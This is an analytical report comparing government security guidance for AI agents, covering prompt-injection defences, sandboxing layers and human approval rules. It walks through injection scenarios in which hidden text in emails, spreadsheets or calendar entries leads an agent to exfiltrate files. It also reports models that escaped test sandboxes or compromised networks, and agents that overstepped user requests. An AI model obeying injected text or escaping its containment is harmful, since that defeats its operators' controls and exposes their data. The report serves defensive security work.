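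Unlike ACS, the NCSC warns against relying on prompts alone. The difference is mostly one of emphasis, because the memory file is only one of ACS's five safeguards. ACS also wants users to isolate the agent and give it its own accounts. If the agent ignored the rule about deleting emails, the user's main mailbox would be safe because the agent would be working in its own. ACS also wants the system settings to require a person's confirmation before risky operations such as sending email, which is much closer to enforcement than a line in a memory file.

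The omission could still mislead people. Writing a rule in a file is much easier than setting up a second computer, so some users will probably do only that. They may then assume that the agent always follows the rule because the harness always loads it. ACS's example makes this more likely, since a user who cares about deleted emails would be better off requiring confirmation in the settings or withholding the permission to delete. Adding a sentence like the NCSC's would have improved the Taiwanese advice.

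If an agent can write to its core memory file, a malicious or mistaken note could end up there and load on every run along with the safety rules. ACS tells users to review and back up the agent's memory regularly, which should help them find and remove such a note. If the harness allows it, users could also keep the rules in a file that the agent can read but not change.

ASD and its partners cover more measures than ACS or the NCSC but give less help in ranking them. They list "do-not-do" rules beside hard constraints, such as software-enforced lists of forbidden actions. They also ask for constraints that agents "cannot override". They don't point out that a rule in a prompt can't meet that standard, so a hurried reader could write a list of prohibitions and think that was enough.

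### How defences fare against attackers who adapt

Developers of defences have often tested them against fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that such tests do little to show how a defence would fare against a real attacker, who can study it and change tactics. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods suited to each. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its developer's rules. The attacks came from automated searches and from a public competition with more than 500 participants.

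Most of the defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but most failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted. The table shows the results for defences that resemble the agencies' recommendations.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
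| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Attacks succeeded far less often in the fixed tests than in the other kind. In the fixed tests, attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and attacks on MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. A buyer who saw only those figures would think the problem was nearly solved.

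MELON, an unusual form of second check, first runs the agent normally and records the actions the model requests. It then gives the model the same outside material with a harmless request to summarise it. If the model requests one of the same actions again, the instruction probably came from the outside material, and MELON raises an alarm. The check depends on the model behaving similarly in both runs, and attackers found text that affected only the first.

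Nasr and colleagues' result for Prompt Sandwiching shows that repeating a request is a poor defence against someone who is trying to override it. The result isn't evidence against the NCSC's advice to repeat critical instructions, because the NCSC recommends repetition so that a rule survives compression, and Nasr and colleagues didn't test that.

The researchers gave their attackers advantages that a criminal may lack. The automated attackers had plenty of computing power, and those attacking filters could see the filter's confidence score after each try. The tests also differed from one defence to another, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove it is the best filter. The study measures whether a determined attacker can beat a defence, not how often attackers do so in practice. Nasr and colleagues consider filters limited but useful, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated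 attacks. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

### How well current models resist prompt injection

Gray Swan worked with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes to test whole models in a three-week public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In each, the attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and conceal it in its reply to the user.

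Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more, so a buyer can't judge a model's resistance from its general reputation.

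Participants in the competition could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that outside attackers rarely have. But they had to succeed in a single exchange, while a real attacker might send a follow-up message. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off, which may have made some of them weaker.

An organisation that buys its agent from one company and a second model to check it from another may get less independent protection than it expects. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, and those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. However, the experiment tested the models as agents, and a model that only has to approve or reject an action may be harder to mislead.

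Models have improved since then, so an agency that wrote its advice in early 2026 may have had a weaker model in mind. In a Gray Swan test that gave attackers 15 attempts, their success rate fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent scenarios. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most resistant model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark. But Opus 5 did much worse than the leading models on Gray Swan's separate benchmark of cheating.

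The choice of model still matters a great deal. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models that produce compliance documents by giving them source documents with planted instructions.

| Model | Average success rate of attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% |

The last three are small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. An organisation that chose a small model to save money or keep its data in house would need to rely much more on other safeguards.

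The averages also hide differences between kinds of attack. Sonnet 5 resisted at least 95% of the attempts to make it override its instructions, leak data, leave things out or break the document's format. Its average attack success rate is higher than those results can explain, so it must have done much worse against some other kind. Attempts to falsify the document succeeded every time against GPT-4o. Least privilege doesn't help much against falsification, because the agent needs no extra permission to write a false sentence in a document that it is supposed to write, so somebody has to check the contents.

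These tests go out of date quickly. Gray Swan has repeated its competition with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company has also launched a public bounty for attacks on complete agent products, including their harnesses. The results should be more useful to buyers than tests of models alone, because the harness controls how outside text reaches the model.

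### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A low success rate for a single attempt can be misleading. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, and the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops 100 attempts in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is the remainder:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

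After 300 attempts the chance is about 95%. An attacker can send 300 emails for almost nothing, and may need only one to work.

Real attempts are not independent, and a test of Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much this changes the failure rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's failure rate against strong attacks after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The middle column below shows what the rate would have been if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success.

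| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The model did better than the simple calculation predicts, probably because it resists some attacks almost every time and is weak against others. Repeating an attack it resists doesn't help much. Even so, a model that stopped about 95% of single attempts failed 63% of the time against someone who made 100. That figure matches the filter's result only by coincidence.

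The calculation can also be too optimistic, because attackers learn from their failures. VentureBeat reported on a test of GPT-5.2 in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% in longer conversations. Limiting the number of tries an outsider gets would help the office manager. If the agent reads mail only from known contacts, an attacker would first have to take over or imitate one of their accounts.

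### What these safeguards do well

Model-level safeguards take little effort to add. The office manager can write a rule in a minute, whereas a new permission may require a request to the IT department or a feature that the product lacks. Many models have already had adversarial training. Even a weak safeguard can therefore be worth having, as long as nobody removes a stronger one because of it.

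Written rules are also well suited to preventing ordinary mistakes. Most emails contain no attempt to override the manager's rules. In the public incident reports that Reward Hacking in the Wild collected, the most common complaint was that agents did more than users had asked. A rule such as "change only the meeting I named, and ask before changing anything else" addresses that directly. There is some evidence that written rules affect behaviour. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations. That test covered harmful requests from users, so it doesn't show how much rules reduce an agent's own mistakes.

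The strongest argument for these safeguards is that some harms can't be described in a permission. The agent needs permission to email the guests about the new date. A mail server can check the recipients' addresses, but it can't easily tell whether the message insults a guest, mentions someone's illness or promises a refund the company never offered. A model can usually judge this. For the same reason, a second model may be more useful for checking what an agent writes than for detecting hidden instructions.

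Filters and checking models raise false alarms, a problem that written rules mostly avoid. Many successful attacks in the study by Nasr and colleagues looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless mail. An office may well switch off a filter that blocks a customer's order. The safety classifiers in Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 for general use, also block some harmless requests, and Anthropic accepts this as a similar trade-off.

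### Keeping the model with tools away from hostile text

A second model can provide much firmer protection if it reads the untrusted text in place of the first one. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe this arrangement, which an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison inspired. One model can use tools but never sees outside text. The other reads outside text but has no tools. Suppose the manager asks the agent to move the meeting to the date in the caterer's email:

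1. The model with tools asks the model without tools to find the date.
2. The model without tools reads the email, including the hidden line about invoices, and outputs its answer.
3. Ordinary code checks that the answer is a date and stores it under a label.
4. The model with tools asks the harness to move the meeting to the date stored under that label.

The hidden line can still make the agent choose the wrong date. It can't make the agent send invoices, because the model that can request emails never receives the line. Code keeps the models apart, so this protection holds even if the model that reads the email is easy to mislead. David C refers developers to this research and wants them to focus on such non-LLM safeguards more than on trying to keep hostile text out.

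The arrangement makes an agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees if they can do any task, so they restrict what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. The office manager could safely ask for a date, a price or a yes-or-no answer from the caterer's email, but asking the agent to do whatever the caterer needs would defeat the purpose, because the email's contents would then determine what the agent does.

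## Safeguards around the agent

Safeguards in an agent's environment limit what the agent can do even when its model makes a harmful request. The UK's NCSC gives the most concrete advice on these safeguards and says agents should always run in a sandbox. A sandbox works best as one of several layers of protection, because any layer may have a flaw and the strongest models have become good at finding flaws.

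### Five layers and what each can stop

Suppose a small accountancy firm uses an agent to turn its clients' spreadsheets into charts. The model writes a short program for each chart, and the harness runs it. One spreadsheet contains a hidden instruction to collect the other clients' files and send them to an outside address, and the model follows it. The firm can still limit the damage at five layers.

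The first safeguard is the harness, which receives every request before it is carried out. Ordinary code in the harness can refuse a request for a tool that isn't on the approved list, or for a file outside the right client's folder. Turner reports that the NCSC also suggests "deterministic provers" for riskier work. These programs use fixed logic to check whether a request obeys a rule, so the same request always gets the same answer.

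General-purpose tools are harder for a harness to control. If the agent can run programs, the harness can inspect the text of each program but can't always predict what the program will do. According to Mascellino, the NCSC tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into an agent framework (another name for a harness).

The second layer is the process or virtual machine in which the agent's programs run. A container limits which files and other programs a program can see, but the program still shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the computer. A virtual machine runs a whole operating system on simulated hardware. In either one, the charting program could access only the spreadsheet that the harness put there. The protection fails if the program exploits a flaw in the shared core or in the software that simulates the hardware, or if someone at the firm,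 to save time, gives the sandbox access to the folder that holds every client's files.

*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a model's tool actions in a sandbox to limit the model's access to external systems. The model itself usually runs elsewhere, often on its developer's servers, so its text still comes from outside the sandbox.

The third layer is the host, the physical computer underneath. If a program escapes its container and the host is a bookkeeper's laptop, the program may find client files, saved passwords and an open email account. A computer that the firm uses only for the agent has much less to steal, but if it is on the office network, it can still try to connect to the firm's file server.

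At the fourth layer, a firewall can block every network connection except those the agent needs. The outside address in the hidden instruction isn't on the approved list, so the agent can't send the files there. This protection matters even for an agent that can only read. Heaton (2026) points out in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that such an agent can leak private data by adding it to the web address of a page it visits. Fetching a page can also trigger actions on the site, such as confirming an order or starting a password reset.

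Network rules can't stop an agent from misusing a site it is allowed to visit. If the firm approves a file-sharing service where anyone can open an account, the agent could upload the files to the attacker's account there. The rules also can't stop the agent from deleting the spreadsheets in its sandbox.

The last layer is the connection between the harness and the model, which usually runs over the internet. The NCSC advises organisations to separate, where possible, the place where the agent's programs run, the systems that support the agent, and the service that runs the model. A program in the sandbox then can't easily rewrite the harness's rules or erase its logs. But separation doesn't make the model's output safer, since harmful and useful requests arrive over the same connection. It also doesn't keep the clients' figures from the company that hosts the model.

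The NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their settings. Suppose a program has a one in ten chance of escaping the container and a one in ten chance of getting past the firewall. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is one in a hundred, but often they aren't independent. If the firewall runs on the host, a program that takes over the host can switch the firewall off, so it is safer to put the firewall on another machine. One careless administrator could also misconfigure both the container and the firewall.

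### The NCSC's two scales

The NCSC ranks network restrictions on a four-level scale. The first two columns below follow Heaton's account, and the last two apply the levels to the accountancy firm.

| Level | What the agent can reach | What the charting agent could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | Look up exchange rates on any site | It sends client files anywhere |
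| 2 | An approved list of destinations | Get exchange rates from one bank's site | It misuses an approved site |
| 3 | Only the model's own service | Chart the figures in the spreadsheet | The model's host receives the figures |
| 4 | Nothing outside, because the model runs inside the sandbox | Chart the figures, using tools the firm downloaded earlier | It draws a false chart or damages files in the sandbox |

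The NCSC recommends starting by denying every connection, then allowing only those the task requires. An approved list is sometimes too crude, such as when an agent must research suppliers the firm has never dealt with. In that case, the NCSC suggests a proxy that requires a person's approval for any communication outside the agreed limits.

Heaton says level 2 closes the route by which a read-only agent could leak data. That is true for unknown addresses, but the agent may still be able to leak data through approved sites, depending on what they let a visitor do. Level 3 has a similar weakness if the model's service also offers web search or file storage, because the agent may be able to use these to send data out. Heaton recommends that buyers ask suppliers which level a product runs at. They should also ask what the permitted sites and services let the agent do.

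Turner reports that the NCSC considers an isolated and disconnected environment the most robust approach for particularly high-risk activities. This corresponds to level 4. The firm would need a model that it can download and run itself, and the small downloadable models in the test of compliance documents were easy to manipulate. Larger ones may resist better but need expensive hardware. The firm might therefore accept a model that is easier to manipulate because the isolated agent cannot send the files anywhere. This is a good choice if the main danger is a leak, but a poor one if the firm is more worried about a false figure in a client's accounts.

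The NCSC's scale for computing isolation is similar. It ranges from running the agent alongside other workloads with no isolation, such as an assistant installed on the bookkeeper's laptop, to running it on dedicated hardware, separate from everything else. Containers and virtual machines are the usual options in between. A virtual machine generally isolates the agent better than a container because it doesn't share the core of the host's operating system.

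An organisation has to use both scales because an agent can score high on one and low on the other. Of the options Taiwan's ACS gives OpenClaw users, a separate computer is at or near the top of the computing scale, and a virtual machine or container is in the middle. But none of the five ACS safeguards restricts the network, so someone who follows them all may still be at level 1 on the other scale. That may be an acceptable risk for someone who gives the agent its own accounts and no secrets. The accountancy firm needs more protection because its agent needs the clients' figures to draw the charts.

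ASD and its partners are harder to place. They recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains, or enclaves, each with its own access rules. *Interagency AI agent guidance*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, also lists segmentation, which divides a network so that a program in one part can't move freely into another. An enclave moves an agent up from the bottom of the computing scale if it keeps other work off the agent's machines. The enclave limits the agent's movement inside the organisation but may still have an open connection to the internet. The same is true of the separate network segment that China's industry ministry platform recommends for OpenClaw. These agencies seem more worried about an agent reaching the rest of the organisation, while the NCSC's network scale mostly concerns what it can reach outside.

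### What changes when a system distrusts its model

Isolation limits what an agent can reach. The zero-trust paper by ANSSI and BSI also covers how the rest of a system should treat an LLM.

Programmers usually let the parts of a program trust each other. If the firm's billing software asks its database for a client's address, the database assumes there is a good reason. Under zero trust, the model loses this privilege even if a reputable company made it and it did well in tests. The other parts treat its output like a message from a stranger. For the accountancy firm, this would change the design in several places:

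- The database decides which files to release by checking which employee asked for the chart. It ignores anything the model says about who is asking.
- The harness checks that the program has produced an image of the expected size and type before it passes the image on.
- If a second agent emails the chart to the client, it treats the caption as untrusted text, because the first model may have copied a hidden instruction into it.

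The French agency singles out three of the paper's recommendations. The first is to limit the system's access rights as needed. The database or file server has to enforce these limits, because a limit that depends on the model behaving well does little to restrict access. In the example, the agent would get access to one client's folder for one task, and a manipulated model couldn't extend that access by giving a persuasive reason.

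The second recommendation is to make the system's decision-making transparent. A model's fluent explanation of why it opened a file may be wrong, and AI models don't always disclose cheating when asked. A more dependable record would contain the text the model received, the request it made and the rule that allowed the request. With it, the firm could trace an odd request to the hidden line in the spreadsheet, but it might still not know why the model followed that line and ignored others like it.

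The third is human supervision of critical decisions. It covers cases where no fixed rule can distinguish a good request from a bad one, such as deciding whether to send a client a tax estimate that looks too low.

Zero trust also has drawbacks. Someone has to write a rule for each connection between the system's parts, and a rule that is too strict will block useful work. Paganini reports that BSI's guide to evasion attacks recommends zero trust alongside model-level safeguards.

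### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

Some designs limit the harm a manipulated model can cause. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. One design keeps untrusted text away from the model that can use tools. Another, called plan-then-execute, lets that model read the text, but only after it has chosen its actions.

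In the researchers' example, a user asks an assistant with access to an inbox and calendar to send today's schedule to the boss. Suppose a calendar entry, which came from an outsider's invitation, contains a hidden instruction to email the company's invoices to a stranger. The agent would work like this:

1. The model reads only the user's request. It writes a plan with two tool calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email the boss's address.
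2. The harness fixes the plan. From now on it will run those two calls and no others.
3. The harness reads the calendar and gives the contents to the model, including the hidden instruction.
4. The model writes the body of the email, and the harness sends it to the boss.

The hidden instruction arrives too late to add a third call, so the agent never opens the invoices. The instruction can't redirect the email either, because the plan already contains the address. This holds even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

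The instruction can still change the body of the email, so the boss might receive a false schedule. In general, an attacker can influence whatever the plan leaves open. If the plan had left the model to find the address in the calendar, the attacker could have changed the address too. The design also doesn't protect against harmful text in the user's own request, which can get there when someone pastes in a paragraph from a website.

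The agent can't safely revise its plan based on what it reads. If a calendar entry says that the room number is in yesterday's email, the agent can't check the email because its plan has no such step. It could make a new plan after reading the calendar, but a hidden instruction there could influence that plan. The design therefore suits routine jobs with predictable steps. It works poorly for investigations, such as finding out why sales fell, because each file determines which one to open next.

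Two related designs make a different trade-off. In one, the model writes a complete program before any outside text comes in. The program can contain conditions, such as sending nothing if the calendar is empty, so the agent can handle situations the model foresaw. The stricter design lets the model choose actions from a fixed list but prevents it from seeing the results. A customer service agent built this way could send a customer the link to their last order, but it couldn't read the order and explain why it was late.

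Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider sandboxes and user confirmation good practice for every agent, as far as possible, and offer their designs as additional safeguards. The charting agent would benefit from both a fixed plan and a sandbox. The plan would stop a hidden instruction from adding an email to the task, and the sandbox would limit the program that draws the chart, whose behaviour the plan doesn't control.

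### Australian and American advice on harnesses and testing

Australia's ASD at first described harnesses mainly as a way to make AI more capable. Its September guidance discusses how they affect risk. iTnews reports that ASD urges organisations to use harness controls because they can't rely on a fix for prompt injection.

A harness can therefore make an agent more dangerous or easier to restrain. A new tool in the charting agent's harness might let the agent search every client's records, while a few lines of code in the same harness could limit the search to one client. Someone who upgrades a harness to get better results should then check whether the old limits still apply.

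In *Securing AI testing environments*, from November, ASD uses "AI testing harness" more broadly, to mean the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure that an organisation uses to manage, constrain, observe and evaluate an agent during a test. This includes much of the sandbox. ASD tells testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and to limit its permissions. It also wants them to fix vulnerabilities and apply the lessons of each incident and evaluation to later tests.

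ASD wrote this advice for tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and for tests in which the organisation has weakened or switched off the model's safeguards. Testers remove these safeguards because refusals would hide what the model could do at its worst, and they rely on the test environment to contain what it does. The advice does not cover agents in ordinary use, and ASD refers their operators to the Five Eyes guidance. A company could still ask what its own agent could do if the model refused nothing.

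The US October guidance also covers testing. Johnson reports that it first recommends designing technical controls for virtual testing environments, then using outside monitoring software to watch for models using tools or privileges they shouldn't have. Experts told CyberScoop, Johnson's publication, that the environments involved in the summer's escapes lacked both. The American agencies want security teams to assess the harness, the host and the wider network as well as the model, since a control at any of these can block internet access or reveal strange behaviour.

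They also tell testers to search their own systems for "persistence mechanisms" and unauthorised communication. An agent might leave a note in one test that another agent finds in the next. Replacing the sandbox with a clean copy after each run would remove notes inside it, but not those in a shared folder or an outside service.

The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems attack a sandbox before anyone relies on it. Testers should use AI systems for this only where an AI that went out of bounds couldn't harm critical systems. An AI system that finds a way out may also use it, so the test needs a second, stronger barrier around the sandbox. The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to restrain the model, and they encourage companies to let independent auditors examine their controls. A small business is unlikely to hire an auditor, but it could ask its supplier whether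 anyone outside the supplier has tried to break out of the product's sandbox.

### How far isolation can be relied on

A December 2026 result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) should lower confidence in any single barrier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

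The institute built Zero Energy to resemble a well-run company's network. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through threat modelling and a security design review, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

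Some of the test conditions helped the models:

- The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the public versions may refuse such work.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The institute told the models to attack a network and didn't test whether they could escape a sandbox. An agent in a sandbox would have to escape first, and the charting agent hasn't been told to attack anything. But if the accountancy firm's agent escaped a container, the firm would also depend on network rules and secure computers. The result shows that competent people can design and review a network and still leave a route that a model finds.

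SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests an Astra model, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of a browser sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Separately, it gained full control of a hardened operating system. A container or an ordinary user account shouldn't be the only barrier between an agent this capable and anything valuable.

The most dependable safeguards remove access altogether, which is why level 4 and dedicated hardware are at the top of the NCSC's scales. A firewall rule or container may contain a mistake that an agent can exploit, but an agent can't steal a file that isn't on its computer or attack an office network that its computer isn't connected to. Removing access is also the least convenient safeguard. The charting agent could work well this way, but an agent that answers customers' email couldn't.

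The model's own behaviour also affects how often a sandbox has to withstand attempts to break out. SecurityWeek reports that Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to jailbreak it for cyberattacks in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. A model that usually declines will try to break out less often, so a hidden flaw in the sandbox may go undiscovered for longer. But an attacker who can keep trying could still succeed, because Astra failed to decline 8.5% of the attempts.

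ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, goes further in its summary of an earlier AISI incident report, saying that with more capable agents, human vigilance matters more than technical barriers. That seems too strong as a general rule. Zero Energy had no defenders, so the result can't show how much they would have helped, and a person would struggle to notice one bad connection among thousands. The claim is more convincing for an organisation that already has good barriers and has stopped checking what happens behind them.

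Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded to the result by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. An organisation with agents could sensibly start by assuming that the innermost barrier has failed and listing what the agent could reach next.

### Which agencies rely most on the environment

The table ranks the advice from that which relies most on environment-level safeguards to that which relies most on the model. It ranks documents rather than agencies because two agencies take different positions in different publications.

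| Rank | Advice | Reliance on the environment | Reliance on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASD on testing environments | Must contain agents whose safeguards may be off | Cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards |
| 2 | US October guidance | Controls at the harness, host and network, on the assumption that agents will exploit flaws | AI systems may help to monitor and test, but not alone |
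| 3 | NCSC interim advice | Agents always in a sandbox, with connections denied by default | Built-in safeguards are a baseline, and "do not rely on prompting alone" |
| 4 | BSI–ANSSI paper | No component trusted by default; limited access rights | ANSSI's summary highlights no measure that depends on the model behaving well |
| 5 | ACS advice | Separate computer or virtual machine, separate accounts | Safety rules in memory, with no warning that the model may ignore them |
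| 6 | Five Eyes guidance | Least privilege, segmentation and isolation where possible | Adversarial training, prompt engineering and "do-not-do" rules, listed beside enforced limits |
| 7 | BSI guide to evasion attacks | Zero trust and minimal privileges | Secure prompts and content filters are central measures |

The first two documents rank highest partly because of their subject, since someone who tests a model with its refusals switched off has little choice but to rely on the environment. Among the documents for organisations that use agents for ordinary work, the NCSC's interim advice relies on the environment most clearly. It is also the only one that gives buyers a scale for judging how isolated a product is.

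Taiwan's ACS ranks above ASD and its Five Eyes partners because it tells readers to isolate the agent before anything else, and only one of its five safeguards depends mainly on the model. A reader who followed only the first item on its list would run the agent on a separate computer or a virtual machine. The order is debatable, because the Five Eyes agencies recommend many more enforced controls than ACS does, and a large organisation that adopted all of them would be far better protected.

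BSI appears at both ends of the lower half because its two documents address different problems. The guide to evasion attacks covers ways to make a model harder to mislead, so much of it is about prompts and filters. ASD's two positions are further apart. The Five Eyes guidance it co-wrote in May lists written rules and enforced limits together, but by November ASD was warning testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards. The summer's escapes happened between the two publications, but the change of subject from deploying agents to testing them may explain as much of the difference.

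## Human approval and supervision

Permissions and sandboxes limit what an agent can do, but they don't determine whether it should take an action they allow. The agencies advise leaving that decision to a person when the action could do serious damage, though they set different thresholds for requiring approval. In one recent experiment, people approved about 40% of the requests that went beyond the agent's task. Approval is most useful for a few important decisions, with other safeguards to limit the damage when the person makes a wrong decision.

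### Three ways to supervise an agent

According to Turner, the NCSC's interim advice distinguishes three arrangements. Suppose an online bicycle shop has an agent that tidies its customer database. The agent finds 600 records that look like duplicates and asks to delete them, but 40 of them belong to different customers who share a name.

- **Human in the loop:** a person approves each action before it happens. The harness holds the request and shows it to an employee, and the records stay in place until the employee agrees. An employee who spots the shared names can save all forty customers. If the employee is at lunch, the agent waits.
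- **Human on the loop:** a person watches the agent and can intervene, but doesn't approve each action. The agent starts deleting at once. At ten records a second it finishes in a minute, so the employee has only seconds to notice the mistake.
- **Human out of the loop:** nobody reviews the agent's work. The shop may first hear of the problem when a customer rings about an order that has vanished.

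The same agent can work under all three, depending on the task. The shop might let it look up records without review, have an employee watch while it corrects addresses, and require approval for deletions. The NCSC says the choice should depend on what could happen if the agent acts unexpectedly. For higher-risk uses, it recommends both human oversight and technically enforced controls, so requiring approval doesn't remove the need to limit the agent's permissions.

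Human-on-the-loop supervision requires someone to be present. If the supervising employee goes home and the agent keeps running, the agent is unsupervised and the human is out of the loop, even though nobody has changed a setting. This is a good reason to follow the NCSC's suggestion of running early trials during office hours.

### When a person must approve

Taiwan's ACS bases its rule on the type of operation. Users should configure the agent so that a person must confirm every high-risk operation each time, which rules out an "always allow" button. The Ministry of Digital Affairs gives three examples of high-risk operations: accessing certificates (files that prove a computer's or person's identity), sending email and running system commands.

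The rule is easy to enforce because the harness only has to check which tool the agent wants to use, not whether a particular email is dangerous. But this means the person has to approve harmless emails too.

ASD and its partners want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or could do serious harm if done wrongly. They name system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress" (data leaving the network). They also want any request to delete logs held until a person has reviewed it. Under these rules, the bicycle shop's agent would need approval to delete customer records but probably not to correct a postcode.

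The guidance is less clear about whether an agent needs approval to send email. Every message to a customer is egress, meaning data leaving the network, so the guidance read literally could be about as strict as Taiwan's rule. The agencies probably meant larger or more sensitive transfers, since they give egress as an example of a serious error, but they don't specify.

The agencies say that system designers or operators must decide when approval is necessary, and may not delegate that decision to the agent. Otherwise a hidden instruction could cause the model to treat deleting 600 customer records as routine, and the request would never reach a person. The agencies also want agents to stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain. That helps when the model detects its uncertainty, but an agent won't stop if it has wrongly identified records as duplicates with high confidence.

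ANSSI and BSI recommend that organisations make critical decisions under human supervision. Supervision is broader than approval, so an employee who watches the agent and can stop it might be enough. Kühn (2025), a BSI official, was firmer when he presented the agencies' joint paper at a conference in Linz in November 2025. In *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, he warned that blindly trusting an LLM's output is dangerous and advised against fully autonomous operation without human oversight.

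Kühn's advice seems to rule out the NCSC's third arrangement. The NCSC calls for human oversight only for higher-risk uses, so an agent could sort bicycle photographs overnight with nobody watching. The difference may be small in practice if BSI would accept a weekly check of the photographs as oversight.

### An agent that takes 400 actions a day

The approver's workload depends heavily on the choice of rule. Suppose the shop's agent also answers customers and takes 400 actions on an ordinary day. The table compares Taiwan's rule with two others. One requires approval for any action the shop couldn't undo. The other, closer to the Five Eyes guidance, requires approval only when the shop couldn't easily undo the action and a mistake would be serious. The figures are invented, and the table counts deletion as high-risk under Taiwan's rule because ACS's three operations are only examples.

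| Action | Times a day | Approvals under Taiwan's rule | Approvals if irreversible | Approvals if irreversible and costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order or customer | 230 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit a record, with the old version kept | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run a system command that only reads or copies files | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Run a system command that overwrites files | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Email a standard delivery notice | 65 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
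| Email a customer about a refund or complaint | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Permanently delete a batch of records | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **400** | **110** | **82** | **17** |

If an employee spends three minutes on each request, Taiwan's rule takes five and a half hours a day. The rule based only on reversibility still takes about four hours, because sending an email can't be undone. A rule that considers both reversibility and cost takes 51 minutes.

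Most of the saving comes from the delivery notices, which are low-risk only if the agent can't change their content. Ordinary code could insert the order number and date into a fixed template. If the model writes each notice freely, any of the 65 could contain another customer's address, and the shop would have reason to check them all.

Taiwan's rule is more reasonable than the Five Eyes rule for the people ACS had in mind. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home might have it send five emails a day, which take a few minutes to check. That person is also unlikely to sort the agent's actions beforehand by how much harm they could do, as the Five Eyes rule requires.

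### How often people approve the wrong thing

The Five Eyes agencies rely heavily on human oversight, even though they warn that an agent's processes can outpace human monitoring. The NCSC similarly warned in its May post, reprinted by New Business, of actions that happen "faster than humans can meaningfully review".

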